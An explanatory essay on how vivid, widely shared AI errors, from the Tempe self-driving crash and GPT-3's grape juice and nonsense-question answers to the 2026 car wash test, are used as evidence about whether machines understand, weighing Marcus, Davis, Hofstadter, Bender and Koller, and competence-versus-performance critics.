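# How vivid publicized AI failures shape beliefs about machine understanding

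## Publicized failures and the meanings of "understanding"

Since the early 2010s, errors by artificial intelligence (AI) systems have regularly made the news, and people have used them as evidence about what machines understand. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2026, several popular chatbots advised users who said they wanted to wash their cars to walk to a nearby car wash.

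People drew much the same lesson from the car wash joke and the fatal Tempe crash. According to MotorBiscuit's *The Viral Car Wash Test Is Exposing a Hilarious Blind Spot*, the chatbots' answers persuaded many people that machines would not take all their jobs. Meredith Broussard responded to the Tempe crash with an article titled *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See* (2018). In *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn't Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*, Fink (2019) saw a larger problem in the investigators' newly released documents on the crash, which was that self-driving technology could not understand and anticipate how people behave. The reasoning in each case is that a system that gets something this simple wrong cannot understand what it is doing. Whether that follows depends on the kind of failure and on what "understand" means, and people who argue about it often mean different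 things by the word.

### Vivid failures

A vivid failure is an AI error that is easy to describe, plainly absurd or shocking, and widely shared. Most AI errors are not vivid. For example, a translation program may choose a slightly wrong preposition thousands of times a day without making the news.

Vivid failures come in three kinds. Blunders in conversation, such as the car wash answer, are easy to reproduce because anyone can type the question and judge the reply. Accidents in the world happen once, and the software is seldom the only cause. In Tempe, the software never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the probable cause was a human operator who was looking at a phone instead of the road. Adversarial examples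 are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly to people, so that a model gets them wrong. Because someone went looking for the failure, its existence is weak evidence of how often the system errs in ordinary use.

Commentators tend to group all three together. *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), first published in the New York Times in November 2018, describes a phone that transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man", a hypothetical self-driving car that fails to notice someone about to cross the street, and stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign. It attributes all of these errors to a lack of humanlike understanding. That could be right, and if a single gap does cause such different errors, their variety is evidence for it. But someone has to show that it does, because a transcription error and a misreading caused by an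 attacker's stickers could easily have unrelated origins.

### Three senses of "understanding"

In the most modest sense of the word, understanding something means performing reliably and flexibly on tasks that call for it. Computer scientists who work on language have mostly used the word this way. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a field that has largely studied whether a system can carry out tasks from start to finish that people believe require understanding. In this sense, an absurd error is direct evidence against understanding, but only as much as one wrong answer among many can provide.

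Other researchers use "understanding" to mean having an internal model of the subject. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) holds that a person who understands a sentence not only extracts its surface meaning but also builds a rich mental model of the situation it describes. It proposes that the brain's language system must pass information to other regions to do this. AI researchers often use the word in the same way. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes two well-known researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who both look for an internal model but reach opposite conclusions. LeCun suggested that current systems are less reliable than humans because they lack the internal models of the world that people and animals learn. Ng thought that language models already have such models and so understand the world to some extent.

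The remaining sense of "understanding" is grasping what words refer to, such as the connection between the word "coconut" and actual coconuts. A system could in principle answer every question about coconuts correctly without understanding the word in this sense.

A program called Othello-GPT shows how much these senses of "understanding" can differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. Researchers trained a small neural network only to predict legal moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, which recovered the position of every piece from the network's internal activity. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real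 one. This showed that the network was using the information the probe had found, and that the probe was not just working out the board itself. A follow-up study recovered the board with an even simpler probe by coding squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

Whether Othello-GPT understands Othello depends on what "understanding" means. If it means having an internal model of the subject, the network does understand Othello, at least as far as the board goes. If it means performing reliably and flexibly, the network mostly doesn't, since it lists legal moves dependably but can do nothing else. If it means grasping what symbols refer to, the network can't understand Othello, according to a well-known argument, because nothing in the training data connected a move's written code to a disc on a board.

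### What the argument from reference predicts

That argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which defines form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. Since intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, no amount of text gives a system trained only on form an adequate signal for learning the relation.

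They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, and eventually starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", and A may accept that, but only because A reads meaning into it. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. They argue that the octopus fails here because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

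Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepted the core claim under some mainstream definitions of meaning but pointed out that, by itself, it predicts nothing about how a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. Bowman's example is a translation program that consults a rich internal model of the world for every sentence. If the program built that model from text alone, then under those definitions no meaning is involved, however good the translations are. Many people have nonetheless read the claim as a forecast that language models will make stupid mistakes.

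Bender and Koller do predict, however, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect its words to the world. Later they take up the objection that, with enough text, the octopus might keep producing sensible replies without learning meaning. They answer that people constantly come up with new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a claim about how learning works, and evidence can count against it, since a learner that picks up general patterns does not need to store every pair. The definition is much harder to refute. If programs trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as programs trained on matched translations, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. If flawless performance could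 not refute the thesis, an absurd error can do little to confirm it.

The argument also has a limited scope, because Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training includes something beyond form, such as labels or photographs paired with text. Many current models take in images, and some run code and receive the result. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, though most of the feedback still reaches the model as text. Philosophers have also criticized the definition. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it because they belong to a community that uses the name. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses proposals that a language model similarly inherits reference from its training text. The question is far from settled. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues report, about half of researchers in language processing agreed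 that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Competence, performance and a clever horse

In any of these senses of understanding, there is a gap between what a system can do and what it does on a particular occasion. Linguists and psychologists call the first competence and the second performance. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They show that both success and failure can mislead, using the example of a student who cheats on a test and gets the answers right without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but panics and gets them wrong. They complain that people who study language models nearly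 always worry about misleading successes and hardly ever about failures like the second student's, which are caused by what they call an auxiliary factor, something outside the ability being tested.

The worry about cheats is old, and its most famous case is a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited Hans tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse correctly tapped a number shown on a card in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present did. On addition problems, Hans got 29 of 31 right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when nobody did. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders, and Hans got 89% right when the questioner was in view and 6% when the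 questioner was not. Hans was responding to cues that questioners gave unknowingly. They leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly at the right number, which stopped it.

Hans also made errors that would have gone viral, such as tapping out Wednesday as the fourteenth day of the week. Pfungst settled the case by repeatedly asking the same kind of question under two conditions and counting the correct answers, rather than by relying on one striking error. The conditions differed only in whether Hans could see the questioner. The blinders might have upset the horse, as nerves can upset a student during a test, but Hans wore them in both conditions and still did well whenever the questioner was visible.

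Researchers have since exposed language models' failures in much the same way. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Bender and Koller cite a study in which its score fell to chance after the experimenters added altered examples so that certain words no longer predicted the answer.

### Jaggedness

When a person fails at something easy, it usually suggests they would fail at something harder. Someone who cannot count to ten, for example, is unlikely to be able to do calculus. AI systems often break this rule. The pattern in which AI succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy is called jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) credits the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some tasks and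 made it worse on others that looked similar. By early 2026, the term had appeared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which noted that systems able to write software and help with scientific work could still be derailed by simple errors in long projects and could not do housework. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks.

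The jagged edge of AI ability moves, sometimes quickly. In 2023, researchers released GAIA, a set of questions meant to be conceptually simple for people. People scored 92%, while the language model GPT-4, with added tools, scored 15%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the human advantage has since shrunk. While AI ability remains uneven, failure on an easy task is not a reliable sign that a system will fail on a harder one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) goes further, calling human intuitions about how AI behavior carries over from task to task "dramatically off the mark".

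### The main cases, 2013–2026

- 2013: Christian Szegedy and colleagues show that changes invisible to people can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph.
- 2014: Google researchers add faint noise to a picture of a panda, and a classifier labels it a gibbon.
- March 2016: Microsoft withdraws its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day, after it posts racist messages.
- May 2016: A Tesla on Autopilot drives under a truck's trailer in Florida, and its driver dies.
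- 2017: Robin Jia and Percy Liang mislead reading-comprehension programs by adding irrelevant text to a passage.
- 2017: Researchers at MIT make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels a rifle.
- March 2018: Uber's test car kills Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.
- 2020: Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis publish everyday reasoning questions that the language model GPT-3 gets wrong.
- October 2023: A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drags a pedestrian whom another car has just hit.
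- May 2024: Google's AI Overviews suggest adding glue to pizza sauce.
- 2024: Chatbots miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry".
- 2026: Chatbots recommend walking to the car wash.

There are roughly four ways to read this list. Some people conclude that these systems do not understand anything, because a system that did would not make such errors. Others think the systems are competent but failed because of some feature of the test or the setting, as a nervous student might. A third view, which grew out of work on adversarial examples, holds that machines respond to real patterns that people do not perceive, so an error that looks insane to a person may be reasonable given what the machine has learned. A fourth view is that the list mostly reflects what people enjoy passing on, since they rarely share screenshots of correct answers.

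These views can be combined, and someone might reasonably hold one about Tay and another about the turtle. But they conflict over how much a single failure can prove, and over whether people, tested the same way, make similar errors. They also conflict over whether such errors will persist. If the lack of understanding runs as deep as Mitchell supposed, newer systems should keep making them, whereas errors caused by a quirk of one model or test could disappear with the next release.

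## The view that absurd errors reveal a lack of understanding

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis are the best-known defenders of the view that absurd errors reveal a lack of understanding. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has also founded AI companies, and Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. Their argument, which many other people have made in looser forms, goes roughly like this:

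1. Anyone who grasped the subject would not make this error.
2. The system made this error.
3. So the system does not grasp the subject, and its correct answers come from something other than grasp.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and usually nobody disputes that the system made the error. Most of the disagreement is about whether someone who understood the subject would avoid it. That premise is too strong if taken literally, since people who understand arithmetic still add wrong now and then. But the argument still works if such a person would make this particular error only very rarely, which is why Marcus and Davis look for absurd errors and ignore ordinary ones.

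How much "the subject" covers also matters. An error about grape juice shows, at most, that a system does not understand grape juice. The claim that it understands nothing would need evidence of errors about many unrelated things.

### Trophies, grape juice and a bathing suit

In October 2019, Marcus began posting errors made by GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI that continued whatever text a user typed. When he typed the start of a sentence about putting two trophies on a table, adding another and counting the total, GPT-2 continued it with "five trophies". Given four plates with one cookie on each, it put the number of cookies at "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed this as a quirk of numbers, on which the network had no special training. Marcus answered in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020) that GPT-2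 did just as badly on questions about objects, locations and causes. He credited it with fluent prose and staying on topic, but concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Marcus and Davis published a selection of the tests that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

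In one of their prompts, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you can't smell it because you have a bad cold, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a defense lawyer due in court finds that his suit pants are stained, but he has a clean and stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff showed him in. It also suggested getting a wide dining table through a doorway by sawing the door in half and removing the top half.

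Marcus and Davis tested several kinds of everyday reasoning, including biological, physical and social, and found errors like these in all of them. This breadth allowed them to generalize from particular errors to the whole system. They concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". On their account, GPT-3 had the juice drinker die because phrases about death often follow phrases like "so you drink it", and the grape juice was irrelevant.

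### Why one error might outweigh many successes

GPT-3 also answered many everyday questions correctly, but Marcus and Davis didn't conclude that it partly understood them. They argue that correct answers come easily to a system trained on a large part of the internet. A system that understood the subject would probably answer correctly, but so would one that had merely seen similar sentences. An absurd error is much harder to reconcile with understanding.

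Marcus tried to show this lack of understanding directly with GPT-2. Given "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it supplied "Greek", and it matched Rome with Italian and Rio de Janeiro with Portuguese. Marcus then tried five smaller places, which presumably appear less often in the training text. GPT-2 gave Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for Cleveland, Trenton and Figueres. Only Figueres, which is in Spain, fit the earlier pattern. The Cleveland answer may be defensible, since a person from Cleveland who mentions being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English. The Mykonos error may reflect ordinary ignorance of where Mykonos is. Still, GPT-2's success with the big cities had suggested that it could work out a language from a location, and it mostly couldn't.

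The full list of tests, which Marcus and Davis posted as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, contains better evidence. They ran the juice story with several contaminants at a temperature of zero, a setting at which GPT-3 always returns its most probable continuation. The drinker died when the contaminant was grape juice, but ended up in the hospital when it was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. Marcus and Davis scored the three hospital answers as successes.

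The bleach and grape juice stories are a minimal pair, two questions that differ in one fact that should reverse the answer. GPT-3 gave both stories a grim ending, so its correct answer about bleach probably depended little on anything it had learned about bleach. The same kind of evidence exposed Clever Hans, and it is stronger evidence than the oddness of the grape juice answer alone.

But the absentminded pouring, the bad cold and the failed sniff in the story all hint that something harmful is in the glass, and a human novelist might well have had the drinker die too. If so, someone who knew that grape juice is harmless could have written GPT-3's answer.

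Marcus has long distrusted AI successes. In an interview for World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* (2026), he described a 1990s experiment that trained a neural network to repeat any binary number it was given. All the training examples ended in the same digit. The network correctly repeated new numbers with that ending but failed on numbers ending in the other digit, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would have repeated both correctly. Marcus also recalled wrongly predicting that IBM's Watson would lose at the quiz show Jeopardy, which seemed to require language and inference. By his account, 99% of the answers turned out to be titles of Wikipedia pages, so Watson mostly had to find the closest matching page.

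In the same interview, Marcus described a finding of his own that counts against this view. For his dissertation, he studied how children learn the English past tense, including errors such as "goed" and "breaked". Researchers had built theories on the assumption that children made these errors all the time. When he went through transcripts of children's speech, he found that children got the past tense right 96% of the time, but people had noticed the errors and overlooked the correct forms.

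A collection of GPT-3's failures could mislead in the same way, as Marcus and Davis acknowledged. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in their 157 tests, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled well. Their list therefore shows that GPT-3 could fail in many areas, but not how often it did.

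Some of the scoring was also harsh. In one test, a diner has soup but no spoon, and GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbor to share his. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody in a restaurant does that, though people surely do behave that strangely sometimes. The whole argument rests on such judgments about what a sensible person would never say.

### What happens when the errors go away

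Rewording a question often fixed GPT-3's answer. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe" when Marcus and Davis introduced the grape juice story as one of a series of questions about whether mixtures were dangerous and offered two options. An optimist would conclude that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and the original wording got in the way. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

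That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about drinks, but a weaker reason to think it had no relevant knowledge, since a system can have knowledge and use it unreliably. One correct choice between two options is also weak evidence that it had such knowledge. Their article doesn't include the same question about bleach, which would have shown whether GPT-3 could tell the two mixtures apart or just tended to answer "safe".

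New models also fixed many of the published errors. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in *My Bet* (2022) that critics kept pointing to tasks that supposedly required true intelligence, and a bigger model of the same type soon did them. Marcus responded in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022) that the question was whether anyone who tried could still find errors of the same general kind, not whether particular strings of text would keep producing them. He thought people could still find such errors.

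Marcus added that OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 on the published examples without anyone outside the company knowing. Others had the same suspicion. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a supposed correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had previously responded with nonsense about the prices of corn and krill, but later it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The identical replies are suspicious, but they do not prove that anyone patched the answer. Even if no one did, a correct answer to a famous question is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct answer to a new one.

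The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that enormous training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He thought that even if later versions of GPT avoided every blunder Marcus and Davis had found, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence.

If blunders count against understanding but their disappearance doesn't count for it, the evidence can only move opinion one way. Marcus's version is better because it includes a prediction that new models will keep failing on new questions of the old kinds. He said that if this ever changed, he could retire.

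### Chess, and what Marcus said in 2026

Marcus found a better example in chess. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (Marcus, 2025), he argued that language models lack world models, meaning stable internal representations that a system keeps up to date about some part of the world. Having a world model is close to the second sense of understanding above, having an internal model of the subject. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said no and explained the rule in detail. Yet in a game a reader sent him, ChatGPT's queen did jump over a knight.

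This example avoids most of the problems with the grape juice story. Whether a move is legal doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, no misleading story precedes the error, and ChatGPT evidently had the rule available. Marcus could also say where such errors should occur. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, and the standard openings appear on countless web pages, so a system can get through them by repeating common sequences. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and memorized games no longer cover them. Marcus wrote that this is where language models often get lost and begin to make illegal moves.

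A system that tracked the board imperfectly would also do well early and slip later, because it would have more changes to keep up with. ChatGPT's illegal moves show that it had no reliable model of the board, but it may still have had an imperfect one. Marcus accepted the Othello work as solid evidence of an internal model in one simple game, but he knew of no comparable result for anything more complicated.

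Some of Marcus's other examples from that year are weaker. In *LLMs are not like you and me* (2025), he complained that OpenAI's GPT-5 could not list all the British prime ministers with an R in their names. It left out Winston Churchill and Tony Blair. He thought any ordinary educated adult could do this after a few seconds with Wikipedia, and blamed the failure on GPT-5's lack of a model of British political history. But language models take in text as tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, so they can have trouble with spelling even when they know the history.

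People were still making this argument in 2026, often with the same contrast between copying and understanding. In February, *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) presented a puzzle in which five letters stand for digits and five numbers built from them must add up to 20,320. ChatGPT missed some of the puzzle's seven solutions. A commenter explained that ChatGPT does not understand math or anything else, and compared it to a student who is sometimes right because he copies homework from friends. The comparison summarizes Marcus and Davis's argument well, but the puzzle is poor evidence for it. The blogger conceded that a student who handed in ChatGPT's solution would have earned a lot of partial credit, and another version of ChatGPT found all seven solutions by writing a program.

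Marcus's position shifted in 2026. The year before, he had written that language models never form proper world models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments. The test's organizers reported that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each environment, with details such as the positions and lengths of its moving parts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the system explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He had argued for years that AI needed such models, so he took this as a vindication. He said the key question was now how robust the ability is.

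One absurd error used to be a reason to say that nothing lay behind a system's correct answers. When everyone agrees that a system builds models of some things, the same error can only show that its models are patchy. How patchy they are is a sensible question, but it is separate from whether the system has a model at all.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried questions that had no sensible answers, whereas Marcus and Davis had mostly asked questions that did. In June 2022, he published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* in The Economist, with nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and GPT-3's answer was October 2016. They asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and the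 answer was toast and fruit. When they asked why the number of President Obama's friends isn't prime, the answer was that Obama himself "is not a prime number".

Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought people usually fail to notice this because they ask easy questions whose answers are already in public text. No such text answers a question about dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, so GPT-3 "just starts babbling randomly".

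Hofstadter's version of the first premise is that anyone with a concept of Egypt would notice that nobody can carry it across a bridge. GPT-3 didn't object, so he concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers. This assumes that GPT-3 would have objected if it could. But a person asked a silly question may play along, and GPT-3 was built to continue text. Nothing in the questions suggested that objecting was an option. If Hofstadter and Bender asked their questions in a single session, each silly answer also became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing, which made another silly answer more likely.

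(The question about the record for walking across the English Channel was a poor choice anyway. In 2015, a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the tunnel underneath it.)

In a post on the forum LessWrong, the user "rictic" tested this assumption by prompting GPT-3 to answer questions about things that had actually happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. The user flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsensical, ran the test once, and reported every answer. GPT-3 answered the real questions and replied "yo be real" to Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense. So GPT-3 could separate at least these questions from ordinary ones, and its failure to do so in The Economist did not prove that it couldn't.

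### Davis's test

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than identifying nonsense. If so, it should also output "yo be real" in response to meaningful questions that hardly anyone would ask.

Davis first fixed a problem with the prompt, which was that people might say "yo be real" to a meaningful question if they could not possibly know the answer. To separate such questions from nonsense, he allowed GPT-3 three responses and included an example of each: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He then asked it roughly two dozen odd questions and published all of the results.

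GPT-3 did reject some meaningful questions. It answered "yo be real" both when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and when he asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. Much more often it answered "I don't know", including to some very easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

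GPT-3 gave seven definite answers, of which five were right and two were wrong. It correctly said that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, but it said the same of April 7, so it failed that minimal pair. It did better on other pairs. It reasonably gave no name for the prophet Amos's mother, and it answered "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster. It also said that Lady Gaga's lawyer does not own the Golden Gate Bridge, although very few people had probably ever raised that question.

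Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to distinguish the three kinds of question better than chance, though the sample was very small, and that it was "certainly not reliable". This seems right, and it poses a problem for both sides. If GPT-3 had only been reacting to unusual questions, it should have rejected far more of them. But anyone with a firm grasp of what makes a question nonsense would not have rejected the question about a hot dog stand.

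### The argument about priors

One commenter on rictic's post defended Hofstadter by pointing out that telling GPT-3 to expect nonsense makes nonsense much easier to detect.

Before reading a question, a system trained on ordinary text has good reason to expect that it will make sense. This starting expectation is its prior. The commenter guessed that the prior probability of nonsense might be 1 in 10,000 without a warning and about 1 in 3 with one. Suppose that GPT-3 should object once it is 80% sure that a question is nonsense, which means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence that it needs:

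odds after reading the question = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the wording would be if the question were nonsense than if it were sensible. Without a warning, the odds that the question is nonsense start at 1 to 9,999, so the ratio has to be about 40,000. A warning raises the starting odds to 1 to 2, so a ratio of 8 is enough.

A ratio of 8 doesn't require much understanding. "Obama" and "prime number" rarely appear in the same question, and neither do "transport" and "Egypt", so a program could flag such questions by noticing unusual combinations of words. A ratio of 40,000 requires more, but someone who knows what Egypt is can reach it easily, because no sensible question asks when someone carried it across a bridge. The commenter compared this to trick exam questions, which catch students who don't know the subject because they never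 become confident enough to say that the question itself is wrong.

The numbers are guesses, but the point holds for almost any reasonable choice of them. GPT-3's success with rictic's prompt shows that it had some information about which questions were nonsense, but not that this information amounted to a concept of Egypt or of a bridge.

The argument is less successful as a defense of Hofstadter's original inference, because rictic's instruction both raised the probability of nonsense and told GPT-3 how to respond to it. Without the instruction, GPT-3 might have failed to object because it couldn't overcome a low prior probability of nonsense. Or it might have "registered" the nonsense, in the sense of representing it internally, and continued in the same silly spirit anyway. The commenter doubted the second explanation because GPT-3's training rewarded it for predicting what people would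 write, and people often object to nonsense. Neither The Economist's questions nor rictic's prompt can separate the two explanations. A better test would tell GPT-3 that it may object but that nonsense will be very rare, which would give it permission without raising the prior much.

### Later models, and Hofstadter's change of mind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, users tried Hofstadter and Bender's questions again and reported that it handled them correctly without being told to watch for nonsense. By the commenter's reasoning, this is more impressive than anything GPT-3 did with rictic's prompt, because no instruction had raised ChatGPT's prior that a question might be nonsense.

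Hofstadter had accepted that neural networks might eventually learn to recognize absurd inputs if they combined language with things like vision and physical action. ChatGPT could neither see nor act at the time, yet it recognized the absurd questions. This result counts against Hofstadter's diagnosis, but it is not conclusive. The questions had been public for nearly six months, and OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, which could have taught it to challenge odd questions in general.

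In 2023, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs about AI were collapsing. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that he now feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He described watching AI reach one supposedly distant goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and conversation. An accumulation of successes changed his mind, even though his article in The Economist had warned people not to trust that kind of evidence. His change of mind doesn't show that GPT-3 had understood his questions, but he no longer thought successes could be explained away so easily.

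The exchange most weakens the premise that anyone who understood the subject would not make the error. GPT-3's answers about Egypt changed when its instructions changed, so Hofstadter could not tell from the original answers whether it was unable to recognize nonsense or had not been instructed to point it out.

It is still reasonable to suspect that GPT-3's correct answers came from something other than understanding, mainly because of Davis's questions and the argument about priors, neither of which depends on how absurd the original answers were. Davis varied the questions and counted the results, including those that went against his hypothesis. He found that GPT-3 was sometimes right about very strange things but could not be relied on. If understanding means reliable, flexible performance, these results are enough to say that GPT-3 fell well short. None of these tests could settle whether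 it had an internal model of bridges or Egypt.

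## The view that errors show limits of performance

GPT-3 answered Hofstadter's nonsense questions as if they made sense until the "yo be real" prompt gave it a way to object. Similarly, infants and animals often fail tests for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, so one failure rarely shows that the ability is missing. Some psychologists and philosophers think machine failures should be interpreted with the same care.

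They argue only that an auxiliary factor may have caused a machine's failure, not that the machine must have the ability it failed to show.

### Infants, a chimpanzee and pieces of airplanes

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone compares machine blunders to the behavior of babies. Babies drop their favorite toys without seeming to worry about gravity, and peek-a-boo appears to surprise them every time. An adult who did this would seem to understand nothing about physical objects. But babies also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists devised a test that only requires looking. Infants watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in midair, and they stared longer at the floating object, which suggests that they expected unsupported things to fall.

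Sometimes a proposed performance limit turns out not to explain a failure. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Since his vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

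Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and machines fair in the same way. Researchers can give machines human limitations, such as blurry vision, or give people machine limitations, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels, as Firestone's own experiments on fooling images did. They can also give people and machines different versions of a task to suit each.

A dispute about image recognition shows why this last option matters. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but if the patch gets any smaller, their accuracy drops sharply. When Ullman and colleagues gave image classifiers the same patches, accuracy declined gradually, and they concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the patches by testing human volunteers. Funke and colleagues later chose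 patches by testing the classifiers, and the classifiers' accuracy then dropped sharply too. People and classifiers still relied on different parts of the picture, but this difference is much smaller than the one Ullman and colleagues had claimed.

### Three auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf apply this reasoning to language models. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a model fail at something it is able to do: task demands, limits on computation while answering, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

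Task demands are what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. The researcher can ask the model which sentence is better, with 1 or 2 as the reply, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Only the first method requires the model to interpret a question about grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of four abilities. Models did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap was largest for models with the fewest parameters and the least training.

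One of Hu and Frank's reasoning puzzles describes a chair and a coat that cost $13 together, with the chair costing $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer, while in the easier version it only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Guessing could explain part of the higher scores on the easier version, since a random choice between two answers is right half the time. But it can't explain the gap on the grammar questions, because both versions of those offered two options.

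Differences in task demands can also distort comparisons between models and people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a dispute over nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", where "are" must agree with "keys" despite the singular nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues found that GPT-2 handled short nested sentences almost perfectly but fell below chance when the sentences included a phrase like "near the cabinet". They concluded that models of this type are fundamentally limited in a way that people are not.

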